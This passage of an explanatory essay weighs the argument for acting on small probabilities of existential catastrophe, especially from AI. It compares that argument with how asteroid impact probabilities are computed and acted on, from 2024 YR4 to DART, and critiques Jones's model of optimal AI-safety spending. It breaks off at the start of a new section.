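# Acting on small probabilities of existential catastrophe: the argument, the asteroid comparison and confidence in long-run forecasts

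## What is the argument for acting on a small chance of existential catastrophe?

An existential catastrophe is an event that kills all humans or permanently destroys humanity's long-term potential. Over the past two decades, several philosophers, lawyers and economists have argued that governments should try to prevent such an event even if it is very unlikely. In a popular version of the argument, a chance of one in a thousand is reason enough to act. People who make this case, lately most often about advanced artificial intelligence (AI), point out that governments already pay astronomers to look out for asteroid impacts that are far less likely. Critics reply that astronomers calculate the probability of an impact from observations, while the probability given for an AI catastrophe is a guess that nobody can check.

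### The terms

The definition covers more than extinction. In *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, Greaves (2023) gives cases in which people survive but the loss is of a similar size. For example, a nuclear war or pandemic could leave a much smaller population that lives at subsistence level and never rebuilds an advanced civilisation, or a totalitarian regime could take permanent control of the world. Greaves adds that extinction is an awkward criterion because humanity will die out eventually, if only when the universe runs down, so the catastrophe would be dying out early.

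Existential risk is the probability of an existential catastrophe over a stated period, such as the next hundred years. A global catastrophe is an event that kills a large share of humanity, whether or not humanity recovers. In a Future of Life Institute podcast interview about his book *The Precipice* (2020), the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord mentions one possible threshold, the death of a tenth of the people on Earth. The Black Death may have reached that threshold, but the influenza of 1918, which killed a few percent, did not. Ord counts neither as an existential catastrophe. Europe lost about a third of its people to the plague, but its civilisation did not collapse.

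A credence is a person's degree of belief in a claim, expressed as a probability. Someone with a credence of 0.3 in rain tomorrow thinks rain is possible but less likely than not. Expected value is the value of each possible outcome multiplied by its probability, added up over all outcomes. A lottery ticket with a one in a hundred chance of paying 500 dollars, and otherwise nothing, has an expected value of 5 dollars. Expected losses are calculated the same way, so if a ferry carrying 500 people has a one in a hundred chance of sinking and killing everyone aboard, the expected number of deaths is 5.

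### The argument in steps

With those terms the argument runs as follows.

1. The probability of an existential catastrophe from some source, over some period, is at least *p*.
2. The catastrophe would be a vast loss.
3. Something affordable would lower the probability.
4. People should weigh a possible loss by its probability.
5. So they should do the affordable thing.

A measure that costs *C* and lowers the probability of a loss *L* from *p* to *q* is worth taking whenever (*p* − *q*) × *L* is greater than *C*.

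The Census Bureau's *World Population Day* (2026) gives a projected world population of 8.2 billion for July 2026. A one-in-a-thousand chance that all of them die amounts to 8.2 million expected deaths, not counting future people. This figure makes the argument persuasive, but it is easy to misuse because it is the most that prevention could save. A programme that removes a tenth of the risk lowers the probability by one in ten thousand and saves 820,000 lives in expectation, while one that has no effect on the risk saves nobody.

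Opponents of the argument reject different premises. Sceptics about AI mostly dispute premise 1. Three of the disputes are about *p*: whether AI resembles an asteroid, how good the forecasters' record is, and whether an unprecedented event can have a reliable probability. Ord lends the sceptics some support in *The Precipice Revisited*, where he says that one of the big challenges of existential risk is that it is speculative, and contrasts it with an asteroid visibly on course for Earth.

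Premise 2 is probably the safest as far as people now alive are concerned, but there is disagreement about the people who would never be born. On a "totalist" view, which measures how good a state of affairs is by adding up the welfare of everyone who ever lives, early extinction is enormously bad. As Greaves points out, the implications are much less clear on "person-affecting" views, which (roughly) count only what is better or worse for particular people. Someone who holds a person-affecting view can still accept the 8.2 million figure. Some people who give strong priority to reducing suffering, or who focus on what humans do to other animals, doubt that extinction would be bad at all.

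Premise 3 gets the least attention, although the conclusion doesn't follow without it. In *The Big One*, a review of an early book on the subject, Parson (2007) points out that if no available measure can reduce a catastrophic risk, the right amount to spend on avoiding it is zero. Some risks might also be so cheap to eliminate that the right amount is far below the expected loss.

Decision theorists debate premise 4. Multiplying the stake by its probability seems like common sense for ferries, but when the probability is minute and the stake enormous, it can lead to absurd choices. Philosophers call this problem Pascal's mugging. It is also hard in practice to multiply by a probability that nobody can estimate to within a factor of a hundred.

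### A chance per century and a chance per year

A probability such as one in a thousand has to be stated for a specific period. If the chance in any one year is *r* and stays constant, the chance over *n* years is 1 − (1 − *r*)ⁿ, which for small chances is close to *n* times *r*. One in a thousand per century is therefore about one in 100,000 per year.

A risk of one in a thousand per year is very different from one in a thousand per century. The Stern Review, the British government's 2006 report on the economics of climate change, used the yearly figure for human extinction, which Fortune (2016) reported as 9.5% over a century. The Stern Review needed a number to decide how much weight to give future welfare, and this one was an assumption with no measurement behind it. Fortune concluded from it that its readers were more likely to die in an extinction event than in a car crash. An American's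 chance of dying in a car crash is 1 in 9,395 per year, so on Stern's figure extinction is about nine times as likely. If the risk of extinction is instead one in a thousand per century, the car crash is about eleven times as likely.

Small annual chances also add up over time, which people tend to overlook. Posner (2008) cites the US Army Corps of Engineers' estimate, made before the 2005 flood, that New Orleans had a 0.33% chance of such a flood in any year. Over the thirty years of an ordinary mortgage, the chance of at least one such flood is almost 10%.

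Expected deaths should be expressed per year because budgets are annual. Posner (2006), in *Efficient Responses to Catastrophic Risk*, converts a tsunami that kills 250,000 people once a century into an average of 2,500 deaths a year, and insists on comparing this annual figure with the annual cost of protection. Similarly, 8.2 million expected deaths over a century become 82,000 a year, about thirty-three times the figure for Posner's tsunami. That is a serious public-safety problem, but of a size that governments know how to think about. Showing that existential risk outranks every other cause would require either a higher probability or counting future generations.

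### Posner, Bostrom and Ord

The argument has changed as different authors have taken it up. Richard Posner, then a US appeals judge, gave an economist's version in the 2004 book *Catastrophe: Risk and Response*, which covers asteroid impacts, a hypothetical particle accelerator accident, climate change and bioterrorism. According to Resources' *The Case of the Menacing Asteroid*, Posner's rule of thumb is that investment in prevention should equal the cost of the disaster times its probability. Posner also used the rule in reverse, dividing what a government now spends on a risk by the loss the disaster would cause. The result is the probability at which that spending would make sense; if the best estimate is much higher, the government is spending too little. Parson thought the book was a mess but found its conclusion, that each of these risks merits more effort, persuasive. It is striking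 now that Posner allowed for future generations simply by doubling the death toll, and set aside superintelligent machines as a threat that was scientifically decades away.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom shifted the argument's focus to the future. Greaves cites his 2013 work for the claim that even a tiny reduction in the probability of such a catastrophe could have very high expected value. Suppose the future could hold 10³⁰ people, a number Ord uses to illustrate this style of argument. Then lowering the chance of extinction by one part in 10²⁰ saves ten billion lives in expectation, more than the number of people now alive. With stakes that large, it hardly matters whether *p* is one in a thousand or one in a trillion, and this is the version of the argument that invites the charge of Pascal's mugging.

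Ord shares the conclusion and is uneasy about the route. In the Future of Life Institute interview Ord says the argument always seemed "a bit like a trick": one cannot find the faulty step and remains unconvinced. *The Precipice* therefore offers several independent reasons. The most obvious is that a catastrophe would be terrible for the people alive when it struck. Others appeal to a debt to the generations who handed civilisation on, or to the possibility that Earth is the only place in the universe with intelligent life. (The reason that moves Ord most is still the long-term future.)

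Ord's probabilities are also not small. Ord puts total existential risk over the next century at one in six, nearly all of it from human activity. Ord argues that natural risks must total less than about one in a thousand per century, because humanity has already survived some 2,000 centuries of them. If the risk were a constant one in a hundred per century, the chance of surviving that long would be about two in a billion. At one in a thousand it would be about 13%, so our survival would not be surprising. The "small" chance in the popular argument is therefore roughly the upper limit on natural risk. No such track record supports the one-in-six estimate. *Some thoughts on Toby Ord’s existential risk estimates* quotes a passage in which Ord tells readers not to treat the book's estimates as completely objective. Ord offers them as a guide to the right order of magnitude.

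### Price's low bar

Price (2024), in *Big bang, low bar*, defends a more modest principle: the larger the possible damage, the less likely it has to be before anyone can safely ignore it. This principle doesn't require astronomical numbers. Huw Price is a philosopher and a former academic director of the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge, so he is not a neutral party. The paper responds to a 2023 editorial in *Nature* that told people to stop talking about a future AI doomsday and attend to the harms of the present.

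Price's main example is the space shuttle *Challenger*, which exploded after launch on January 28, 1986, killing its crew of seven. It exploded because the O-rings, elastic seals in the booster rockets, failed after a very cold night. Engineers at Thiokol, which supplied the parts, had warned of a catastrophe six months earlier. On the eve of the launch they argued for hours against going ahead, and at first their managers agreed with them. NASA officials objected ("My God, Thiokol," said one, "when do you want me to launch – next April?"), and the managers gave way. NASA's management told the commission of inquiry that it aimed for a risk of catastrophic failure of 1 in 100,000. The engineers whom the physicist Richard Feynman surveyed for the commission put the real risk at about 1 in 100.

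Price reasons that if seven lives warranted that much caution, eight billion warrant much more. Price suggests commercial aviation as a very crude upper bound on acceptable risk, at about one serious accident per 10 million flights. But Price never says what would count as a flight for AI, and one in 10 million per AI system, per year and per century are very different standards.

Price also puts the burden of proof on anyone who wants to set aside a risk to everyone. They have to be extremely sure, even if they are experts in AI. Price compares this to emergency rooms, which admit many people who turn out not to be having a heart attack, because sending home someone who is having one is so much worse than admitting someone who isn't.

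The obvious objection is that the shuttle engineers had "objective" probabilities based on evidence, and nobody has those for AI. Price answers that the difference is one of degree, since there were no large statistical trials of the shuttle either. Price adds that risk managers routinely work with contested numbers from expert judgement, and have no alternative because doing nothing is also a choice. That last point seems right. The claim about degree is weaker, since the Thiokol engineers had designed the system whose failure they predicted, and Price concedes that expertise on AI is less clear-cut. Still, two groups looking at the same shuttle hardware gave estimates that differed by a factor of a thousand, and the lower estimate of the risk was wrong, since shuttles were lost on two of 135 flights.

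### What would follow

Even if a small chance of catastrophe is enough to take a risk seriously, that alone doesn't justify expensive action. People who argue about such risks tend to conflate the claim that a risk deserves study with the claims that it deserves substantial spending and that it justifies restricting a technology.

Almost any probability that one cannot confidently call negligible is enough to justify studying a risk, because study costs little and can change the estimate of *p*, as it did for asteroids. Price's principle alone supports this conclusion. Substantial spending is harder to justify because the argument then depends heavily on premise 3, so someone must say what the money would buy and roughly how far it would lower the risk.

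Restricting a technology is the most demanding conclusion, because it gives up everything the technology would have done for people. Posner's accelerator example shows how much the answer can depend on the estimated risk. Some physicists had suggested that a collider at Brookhaven National Laboratory could create a "strangelet", a speck of exotic matter that would convert the Earth into more of itself. Parson reworks Posner's calculation. Posner found that the collider was worth 400 million dollars more than it cost if the danger was ignored, but 100 million dollars less than it cost if it had a 1-in-10-million annual chance of destroying the Earth. A team at the European laboratory CERN, however, had put the chance at no more than 1 in 500 million, and on that figure the collider is well worth running. Parson saw no way to limit the risk except to close down or sharply restrict the research,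 and doubted that anyone would settle such a matter by calculation. Ord put the risk of existential catastrophe much higher, at one in six, yet in 2020 he advised against trying to slow technological progress, arguing that other countries would run ahead and that the few people who cared about existential risk had better uses for their energy.

The claim that even a one-in-a-thousand chance is enough to justify action is about how to respond to a probability. It gives no reason to be confident that the chance is actually that high, which requires evidence about the world. A person can agree that 1% would be more than enough and believe that the true figure is 0.001%, in which case the expected deaths fall from 82 million to 82,000.

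The second claim is easier to defend because it sets a minimum probability rather than an exact one. Anyone who puts the chance below one in a thousand must be more than 99.9% sure that the catastrophe won't happen, and few people can justify that much confidence on hard questions. Ord reasons this way about nuclear war and extreme climate change. He finds it difficult to name a mechanism by which either would wipe out humanity, but also difficult to be more than 99% confident that humanity would survive. This reasoning can't apply to every catastrophe someone might invent, because if a thousand of them each had a one-in-a-thousand chance of being the one that ends the world this century, the end would be certain. There must be some specific reason to take the danger in question seriously.

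Many of the people who worry most about AI put the risk of catastrophe far above one in a thousand. Price rejects the charge of Pascal's mugging because the probabilities people claim for an AI disaster are "very far from tiny". Someone who believes the chance is one in ten doesn't need an argument about small probabilities, but their case depends on that estimate.

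## How does asteroid defence handle small probabilities?

Astronomers use two probabilities for asteroid impacts. The background rate is how often objects of a given size strike Earth on average, including objects nobody has found yet. An impact probability is the calculated chance that a particular asteroid hits Earth on a particular date. When people say that governments prepare for very unlikely impacts, they usually have the background rate in mind. The rules for responding to a specific asteroid are based on its impact probability, which must be much higher than the background rate to trigger a response.

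### The background rate

Asteroids a metre or so across hit the atmosphere dozens of times a year, so astronomers can count the fireballs. Larger objects hit less often, with frequency roughly following a power law in size. According to one fit to fireball records, which *Asteroids Impacting the Solar System Planets and the Moon. II* (2026) compares with other evidence, objects at least *D* metres wide hit about 37 × *D*^(−2.7) times a year. Each time the size doubles, impacts become about six and a half times rarer. For objects of 10 m or more, the formula gives one impact every 13 or 14 years.

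The formula is a rough guide even at small sizes. For objects over 7.5 m it gives one impact every six years, but the same paper lists a rate almost three times as high, derived from 14 recorded impacts. Extending the formula a thousandfold in size, to 10 km, gives one impact every 1.7 billion years, but the latest model of large asteroids implies that such impacts are several times more frequent.

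Craters provide a check on the estimated impact rates for larger asteroids. An asteroid about 1 km wide makes a crater 20 km wide. *Debiased orbit and absolute-magnitude distributions for near-Earth objects* (2018) compares estimates of how often such craters form on Earth, based on lunar craters, Earth's craters and a model of the asteroid population. The three estimates agree well, at about one crater every 700,000 to 800,000 years, although the two based on crater counts each have an error of around 40%. The lunar estimate is useful because Earth's crater record is incomplete. *The depletion of the asteroid belt and the impact history* (2025) explains that the impact structures geologists have studied represent only about 6% of the surface, and that erosion and plate tectonics have erased the oldest ones.

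The largest impacts are so rare that there are hardly any to count. An object about 10 km wide probably caused the extinction of the dinosaurs some 66 million years ago, and *Solar System Objects Observed in the SDSS Commissioning Data* derives a rate of about one per 100 million years from this single event. This gives the usual figure for an extinction-level impact, one in 100 million per year or one in a million per century.

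The true rate is probably lower. Nesvorný and Roig (2017), in *Dynamical Origin and Terrestrial Impact Flux of Large Near-Earth Asteroids*, found that estimates for 10 km asteroids ranged from 0.5 to 7 impacts per billion years. They traced the disagreement to researchers wrongly applying the chance of impact for small asteroids, whose population they knew well, to large ones, which leave the asteroid belt by different routes and are less likely to hit Earth. A model by Nesvorný, Bottke and Marchi (2021), in *Dark Primitive Asteroids Account for a Large Share of K/Pg-Scale Impacts*, gives two to four impacts per billion years. One in a million per century, or ten per billion years, is therefore a fair round number, but it might be too high by a factor of five.

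### The chance that a known asteroid will hit

Once astronomers have found an asteroid, they can estimate its individual chance of hitting Earth instead of relying on average impact rates. Each observation records the asteroid's position in the sky at a given time. A computer finds the six numbers that describe the best-fitting orbit and estimates how far off they could be. Astronomers then generate thousands of slightly different orbits that fit the observations, project each one forward under the gravity of the Sun, planets and Moon, and count how many end in a collision.

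*Observation Timelines for the Potential Lunar Impact of Asteroid 2024 YR4* (2026) describes a sample of 10,000 possible orbits for an asteroid that seemed to have a chance of hitting the Moon in 2032. The asteroid hit the Moon in 426 of them, which gives an impact probability of 4.26%. A separate simulation in *The Potential Danger to Satellites due to Ejecta* (2025) gave 4.1%, with an error of 0.2 percentage points.

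The impact probability describes astronomers' uncertainty about the orbit, because the asteroid is already on a path that either hits or misses. Smithsonian Magazine's *The Riskiest Asteroid Ever Is No Longer a Threat* quotes the astronomer Richard Binzel calling any number between zero and one "just the space of your uncertainty".

### The case of 2024 YR4

Astronomers discovered the asteroid 2024 YR4 on 27 December 2024 with a telescope in Chile that belongs to ATLAS, a NASA-funded warning system. They initially estimated that it was 40 to 90 m wide. Automated systems soon identified a small chance that it would hit Earth on 22 December 2032.

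On 29 January 2025 the chance of impact was 1.3%. In *Near Earth Asteroids*, Kofler describes what followed from inside the UN Office for Outer Space Affairs. The International Asteroid Warning Network (IAWN), a group of organisations that find and track asteroids, notified the office, which then notified every UN member state. This was the first asteroid to meet the criteria for such a notification. A later measurement put its width at about 60 m, large enough to cause severe blast damage up to 80 km away. An impact would have been a disaster for a city but nowhere near a global catastrophe.

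The estimated chance that 2024 YR4 would hit Earth kept rising. On 18 February the European Space Agency (ESA, 2025) put it at 2.8%, just above the 2.7% that the much larger asteroid Apophis had briefly reached in 2004. NASA's figure peaked at 3.1%. The two agencies calculate their figures independently, so their close agreement is reassuring. Then one night of new data cut NASA's figure to 1.5%, as Scientific American's *‘City Killer’ Asteroid’s Earth Impact Risk Rises and Falls Again* (2025) reported. By 24 February NASA's figure had dropped to 0.004%, and ESA's *Asteroid 2024 YR4 no longer poses significant impact risk* (2025) gave 0.001% the next day. *The discovery and characterization of Earth-crossing asteroid 2024 YR4* (2025) reports that astronomers had submitted about 440 observations of the asteroid by the start of March.

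That left a chance of about 4.3% that the asteroid would hit the Moon. By then it was moving away and fading, and astronomers widely assumed that they would not see it again until 2028. But one team calculated that the James Webb Space Telescope might just be able to detect it twice in February 2026. De Wit, Rivkin and colleagues (2026), in *JWST Observations of Asteroid 2024 YR4 Rule Out a 2032 Lunar Impact*, report that observations on 18 and 26 February reduced the uncertainty about the encounter more than thirtyfold. They now expect the asteroid to pass 22,900 km from the Moon's centre, give or take 800 km. Astronomers knew the asteroid's path more precisely, but the path itself had not changed, as NASA (2026) points out.

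### Why the chance rose before it collapsed

An asteroid that will miss Earth often looks more dangerous for a while as observations improve. At first, its possible positions on the day of the encounter cover a huge region, and Earth takes up a tiny part of it. New observations shrink the region. As long as Earth remains inside, it takes up a growing share of the region, so the impact probability rises. Once the region no longer includes Earth, the probability drops to almost zero.

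De Wit and colleagues give figures for the Moon that can serve as a worked example. The figures describe where the asteroid will cross a plane near Earth, measured along a single line. Before the Webb observations, the best estimate was −269,000 km, with an uncertainty (one standard deviation) of 23,000 km. The asteroid would hit the Moon if the true value lay between −260,500 and −257,870 km, a strip 2,630 km wide. Assuming a normal distribution, the chance that it lay in this strip was about 4.2%.

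If the best estimate had stayed the same while the uncertainty shrank, the chance of a lunar impact would have risen to 6.5% at an uncertainty of 10,000 km, then fallen to 3.2% at 5,000 km and about 0.001% at 2,000 km. The Webb observations instead moved the best estimate to −280,610 km and cut the uncertainty to 720 km, which put the edge of the strip 28 standard deviations from the best estimate.

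Astronomers should still not expect the chance to rise on average, because if they did, they ought to raise their estimate immediately. Of all the asteroids that reach a well-calculated 1.3%, about one in 77 should go on to 100%, and the rest should fall to zero, many of them after a temporary rise. Astronomers can't yet check this against a long record, because so few large asteroids have passed 1%. Apophis and 2024 YR4 both turned out to be harmless, but if their peak probabilities were right, there was a 94% chance that both would be. The reason to trust the percentages is that the same orbital calculations predict the positions of asteroids very accurately.

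The pattern is hard to explain to the public. Hirabayashi (2025), an aerospace engineer at Georgia Tech, thinks that an impact probability alone may not give people useful guidance, and suggests waiting for more data or developing new measures before alarming them.

### When governments act

Space agencies agreed in advance which impact probabilities should lead to which responses. In February 2017, the Space Mission Planning Advisory Group (SMPAG), a group of about 20 agencies, accepted the three thresholds set out in its *Recommended Criteria & Thresholds for Action for Potential NEO Impact Threat*.

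| Response | Impact probability | Time to impact | Size of object |
|---|---|---|---|
| IAWN issues a warning | above 1% | no limit | over 10 m |
| Civil protection planning begins on the ground | above 10% | within 20 years | over 20 m |
| SMPAG begins planning space missions | above 1% | within 50 years | over 50 m |

SMPAG describes the 1% threshold for warnings as a compromise between alarming people needlessly and telling them too late. It also chose 1% because ordinary people and governments can understand it. Under an earlier SMPAG draft, IAWN would have warned of any possible impact by an object over 10 m, however unlikely. Planning on the ground requires a higher probability because officials can't plan an evacuation until they know roughly where the asteroid would land. The 20 m limit reflects the 2013 explosion over Chelyabinsk, Russia, when an object about 18 m wide did a surprising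 amount of damage. Space missions have the longest time limit because engineers may want to send a probe to study the asteroid before they try to deflect it.

These thresholds set the same minimum probability, 1%, for a 50 m asteroid and a 10 km one. If they had been derived from expected deaths, the minimum would fall as the asteroid's size increased. In practice, a one-in-a-thousand chance of a 10 km impact would surely cause an uproar, even though it is below the threshold. Still, it helps to have settled the thresholds in advance. Kent (2003), in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, argued for doing this with all catastrophic risks, after physicists had reassured the public about the Brookhaven collider without any agreed standard of acceptable risk.

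Even crossing a threshold doesn't lead to much action at first. 2024 YR4's chance of hitting Earth passed 1%, and it was probably over 50 m wide, but SMPAG decided it was too early to plan a specific mission and kept monitoring the asteroid. That was sensible, because more observations were cheap and likely to settle whether the asteroid would hit Earth, which they did within weeks.

An asteroid with a one-in-a-thousand chance of hitting Earth would not meet any of the three thresholds, so the rules would not call for governments to plan a mission against it. The earlier SMPAG document lists 2000 SG344, an asteroid about 37 m wide with a combined 0.22% chance of hitting Earth between 2069 and 2113. That chance was about twice one in a thousand, but still too low for a formal warning.

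NASA's first large telescope survey aimed to find 90% of the near-Earth objects over 1 km wide, which strike roughly once in a million years. The United States paid for the search even though the chance of such an impact in a given century is about one in 10,000. "Contingency planning" for asteroids can therefore mean a standing programme of surveys and tests, which governments fund at very low background rates, or a response to a particular object, for which they look for at least a 1% chance of impact. The survey is a good precedent for studying a risk with less than a one-in-a-thousand chance of happening, but a much weaker one for taking emergency measures.

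### What the surveys found and what DART changed

Astronomers surveying large objects found none on course to hit Earth for at least the next century. This puts the chance of an impact this century below the background rate, which is an average over millions of years, calculated without these observations. If astronomers have found 90% of the 1 km asteroids and know that those will miss, the chance that one will hit Earth this century falls from about one in 10,000 to about one in 100,000.

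Coverage of smaller objects is much worse. Marks (2022) reports in *The Worst Case* that by 2021 astronomers had found about two-fifths of an estimated 25,000 near-Earth objects large enough to devastate a region. More than a million are large enough to destroy a city, but astronomers at the time knew of only about 25,000 objects of all sizes. An object like 2024 YR4 strikes Earth about once in a thousand years, according to Live Science's *'Just the tip of the iceberg'*, so the chance per century is almost 10%. Most of the remaining work therefore concerns impacts that are not especially improbable.

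NASA is building a space telescope, NEO Surveyor, to find more near-Earth asteroids. It will search in infrared light, which helps it detect dark asteroids that reflect little sunlight but give off heat. In May, NASA's *Near-Earth Object Surveyor* (2026) described the spacecraft as undergoing integration and testing, with launch no earlier than September 2027. In October, NASA (2026) reported progress on the telescope's sunshade. Better surveys will also produce more scares, since many of the small asteroids they find will become too faint to observe before astronomers can determine their orbits precisely. De Wit and colleagues expect that follow-up observations, rather than discoveries, could then become the bottleneck.

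Finding an asteroid only helps if someone can do something about it. On 26 September 2022 NASA's Double Asteroid Redirection Test (DART) crashed a spacecraft into Dimorphos, an asteroid about 150 m wide that orbits a larger one, Didymos. Neither was a threat to Earth. The mission cost 330 million dollars, according to Physics World's *European Space Agency launches Hera mission to investigate asteroid ‘crash-scene’*. Before the collision Dimorphos took about 11 hours and 55 minutes to orbit Didymos. DART shortened this by about 33 minutes, or nearly 5%. Part of the push came from rock and dust that flew off the surface in the opposite direction.

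A deflection can be small if it comes early. A change in speed of one centimetre per second moves an asteroid more than 3,000 km in ten years, and the resulting change of orbit adds to that. But engineers need to predict the size of the push, which depends on what the asteroid is made of and how it holds together.

ESA sent a second spacecraft, Hera, to find out what DART's impact had done to the asteroid Dimorphos. *First Images Reveal Results of NASA's Asteroid-Smashing Mission* (Greenwood, 2026) describes Hera's first detailed pictures, which ESA released in November 2026. Scientists had debated whether the impact had left a crater, changed the asteroid's shape or done neither. The pictures show that DART flattened one whole side of Dimorphos into a crater the size of a sports stadium. Dimorphos is also tumbling, and hundreds of boulders are orbiting the pair of asteroids. Hera should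 move closer in December and release two small satellites in January 2027, partly to study the interior of Dimorphos.

Governments have shown that deflection can work at a known cost against asteroids that could destroy a city, which is the kind of evidence premise 3 of the argument requires. DART is much weaker evidence about extinction-level impacts, because a 10 km asteroid has nearly 300,000 times the volume of Dimorphos.

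### Marks's criticism

The philosopher Joel Marks thinks planetary defence has its priorities wrong. He complains that agencies concentrate on asteroids that could destroy a city or region because those are the most likely to hit, although risk also depends on the size of the loss. An object the size of the one that killed the dinosaurs could end civilisation or wipe out humanity. If such an object came from the outer solar system, astronomers might first see it at about the distance of Jupiter, less than a year before impact. Building and launching a mission from scratch would take far longer. Marks therefore wants the greatest feasible effort now, including nuclear explosives that are ready to launch or already in space.

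Marks is right that probability alone should not set priorities, but it isn't obvious that the agencies have made this mistake. If everyone within 80 km of a 2024 YR4-sized impact died, the average toll would be about 320,000, based on the Earth's average population density, oceans included. At one impact per thousand years, that comes to at most 320 deaths a year. An asteroid that killed all 8.2 billion people once every 100 million years would cause an average of 82 deaths a year, or between 16 and 33 using newer estimates of the background rate. NASA's first big survey looked for asteroids of about 1 km, which would cause more deaths than either, an average of 820 a year, if they killed a tenth of humanity once every million years.

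So Marks's case has to depend on the people who would never be born, and he does count them. He cites a calculation by Jason Matheny in which a 20-billion-dollar defence system is well worth its cost even if the chance of extinction by impact is only one in a million per century, provided that the calculation includes later generations.

Marks also objects to the claim that surveys reduce risk. Finding harmless asteroids doesn't divert one that is on its way, and a low average rate doesn't rule out an impact next year. Both points are true, but neither helps anyone decide how much to spend. Governments have to act on what they know, and a thorough search that finds no large asteroid on course for Earth is a good reason to think an impact less likely. In a footnote, Marks suggests that the stakes are sometimes so high that the mere possibility of disaster justifies a significant response,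 whatever the probability, but that reasoning would justify preparing for almost anything.

The criticism has more force for comets. Many spend most of their time far beyond the planets, so a survey can't list them decades in advance. Marks cites an estimate that asteroid impacts are about 100 times more frequent than comet impacts, but that a comet can carry more than 100 times the energy, which would make the two dangers nearly equal. At extinction level, however, comets seem to be a much smaller danger. *The Chicxulub Impactor* (2021) estimates that a comet large enough to do what the dinosaur-killing object did arrives about once in 3.8 billion years, or a chance of one in 38 million per century. (Some researchers have argued for a much higher rate, on the theory that large comets break into many fragments, but the paper finds their assumption about the number of fragments poorly justified.)

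When the probability is this small, the side effects of the defence start to matter. Marks admits that a stockpile of nuclear explosives is itself a danger to the world. If keeping them ready raised the annual chance of a war that ended humanity by more than about one in four billion, it would do more harm than the comets it was meant to stop. Marks replies that waiting for a safer technology is pointless, because any technology powerful enough to deflect a 10 km object could also serve as a weapon. That may be true, but it doesn't justify building the dangerous technology now.

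## How much spending would a one-in-a-thousand risk justify?

How much to spend on preventing a catastrophe depends partly on what people would pay for a slightly better chance of staying alive. Governments put a price on this with the value of a statistical life, the amount they assign to preventing one expected death. In the United States, it is about 10 million dollars.

The name "value of a statistical life" is misleading, because the figure measures what people would pay for small reductions in their own risk of death, not the price of a particular person's life. If 10,000 people each face a one-in-10,000 chance of dying this year, and each would pay 1,000 dollars to avoid it, together they would pay 10 million dollars to prevent one death on average. Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, explain that US agencies mainly infer this value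 from the extra wages people earn in dangerous jobs, while European agencies tend to ask people directly what they would pay. The US Department of Transportation used 11.8 million dollars for 2021, within a range of about 7 million to 16.5 million.

At 10 million dollars a life, removing a 0.1% risk of death is worth 10,000 dollars a person. For 340 million Americans that comes to 3.4 trillion dollars, about 11% of a year's gross domestic product (GDP), the value of everything the economy produces. That is the price of removing the whole risk, so a programme that removed a tenth of it would be worth 340 billion. (Researchers usually measure these prices for risks of around one in 10,000. The price per unit of risk must fall eventually, since hardly anyone could pay 10 million dollars to escape certain death, but at one in a thousand the error is probably small.)

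### Jones's model

The harder question is how much of the risk money can remove. A Stanford economist has tried to build this into a model of AI risk. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, imagines a typical person who divides their income between consumption and safety for a period of *T* years. At the end of the period, either everyone dies or life goes on. If the person spends *x* on safety, the risk is

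δ(*x*) = (1 − φ)δ₀ + φδ₀*e*^(−α*x*)

Here δ₀ is the risk if nobody spends anything, φ is the share of that risk that spending could remove, and α measures how fast spending removes that share. Each extra dollar removes less risk than the one before, and with unlimited spending the risk falls to (1 − φ)δ₀.

The person should keep spending until another dollar of safety is worth no more than another dollar of consumption. Jones writes this condition as

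*u*′(*c*) = −δ′(*x*)β*V*

The left side is the satisfaction from one more dollar of consumption. On the right, −δ′(*x*) is the fall in risk that one more dollar buys, *V* is the value of the rest of the person's life, and β discounts that value because it lies in the future.

In Jones's baseline, the risk is 1% over ten years and spending could remove at most half of it. Spending a whole year's GDP would remove half of that, cutting the risk from 1% to 0.75%. Jones values a life at 10 million dollars, or 180 years of average consumption, and gives future generations no weight. Optimal spending is then 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years, which leaves a risk of 0.67%. It falls to 8.3% of GDP if the initial risk is halved, and to 5.9% if spending could remove at most a fifth of the risk.

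Jones defends such large numbers by comparing them with the US response to Covid-19. By his figures, the United States gave up about 4% of GDP in response to a disease that killed roughly 0.3% of the people it threatened. He admits the analogy has many limitations, and there is little reason to think 4% was the right amount.

Because the inputs are so uncertain, Jones also ran 10 million simulations with values drawn at random. The initial risk ranged from 0% to 2%, the share of it that spending could remove from 0% to 100%, and the value of a life from 5 million to 15 million dollars. Optimal spending averaged 8.1% of GDP. It was at least 1% of GDP in 65% of the runs and zero in 33%. Gilson (2026), who interviewed Jones for Stanford's business school, puts 1% of GDP at more than 310 billion dollars a year. Jones told Gilson that the right number was "way bigger than anything we're spending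 now".

However, the average is a poor guide to how much spending a one-in-a-thousand risk would justify. Jones made every risk between 0% and 2% equally likely, so only one run in twenty had a risk below 0.1%.

### Why a 0.1% risk gives zero

Spending is zero when even the first dollar buys less than a dollar's worth of safety. Jones shows that this happens, approximately, when

ξ*T* × WTP < 1

ξ is the share of the removable risk that a year's GDP would eliminate, so ξ*T* measures the effectiveness of spending over the whole period. In the baseline it is 0.5 × 10, or 5. WTP, for willingness to pay, is the expected value of the lives that the removable risk threatens, measured in years of income. After ten years' ageing and discounting, Jones puts the value of a remaining life at about 120 years of income. Multiplying by the 1% risk and the removable half gives 0.6. The product is 5 × 0.6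 = 3, well above 1, so spending is worthwhile.

If the risk is 0.1% and everything else stays the same, willingness to pay falls to 0.06, and 5 × 0.06 = 0.3. The first dollar buys 30 cents' worth of safety and later dollars buy less, so the best amount to spend is nothing. Jones's exact formula gives 42 cents, with the same conclusion, and puts the break-even point at a risk of about 0.24%. In the model, optimal spending is zero below that point and reaches 8.3% of GDP at a risk of 0.5%.

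The model seems to have a more basic problem, in that it understates the cost of safety by a factor of ten. In the baseline, spending a year's GDP, about $85,000 a person, cuts the risk by a quarter of a percentage point. At $10 million a life, that cut is worth only $25,000 a person. Yet the supposedly optimal plan costs 15.8% of income for ten years, about $134,000 a person, and reduces the risk by a third of a percentage point, which is worth about $33,000. The mismatch appears to arise because Jones compares the value of a remaining life, measured in years of consumption, with the loss of one year's consumption, although the spending lasts ten years.

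If all ten years of costs count, the factor *T* drops out of the test for zero spending. At Jones's baseline risk of 1%, the test then gives 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3, so optimal spending is zero. Spending becomes worthwhile only at a risk of about 2.4%. Optimal spending for a one-in-a-thousand risk is still zero, but the 15.8% and 8.1% figures are probably much too high.

### What the first dollars buy

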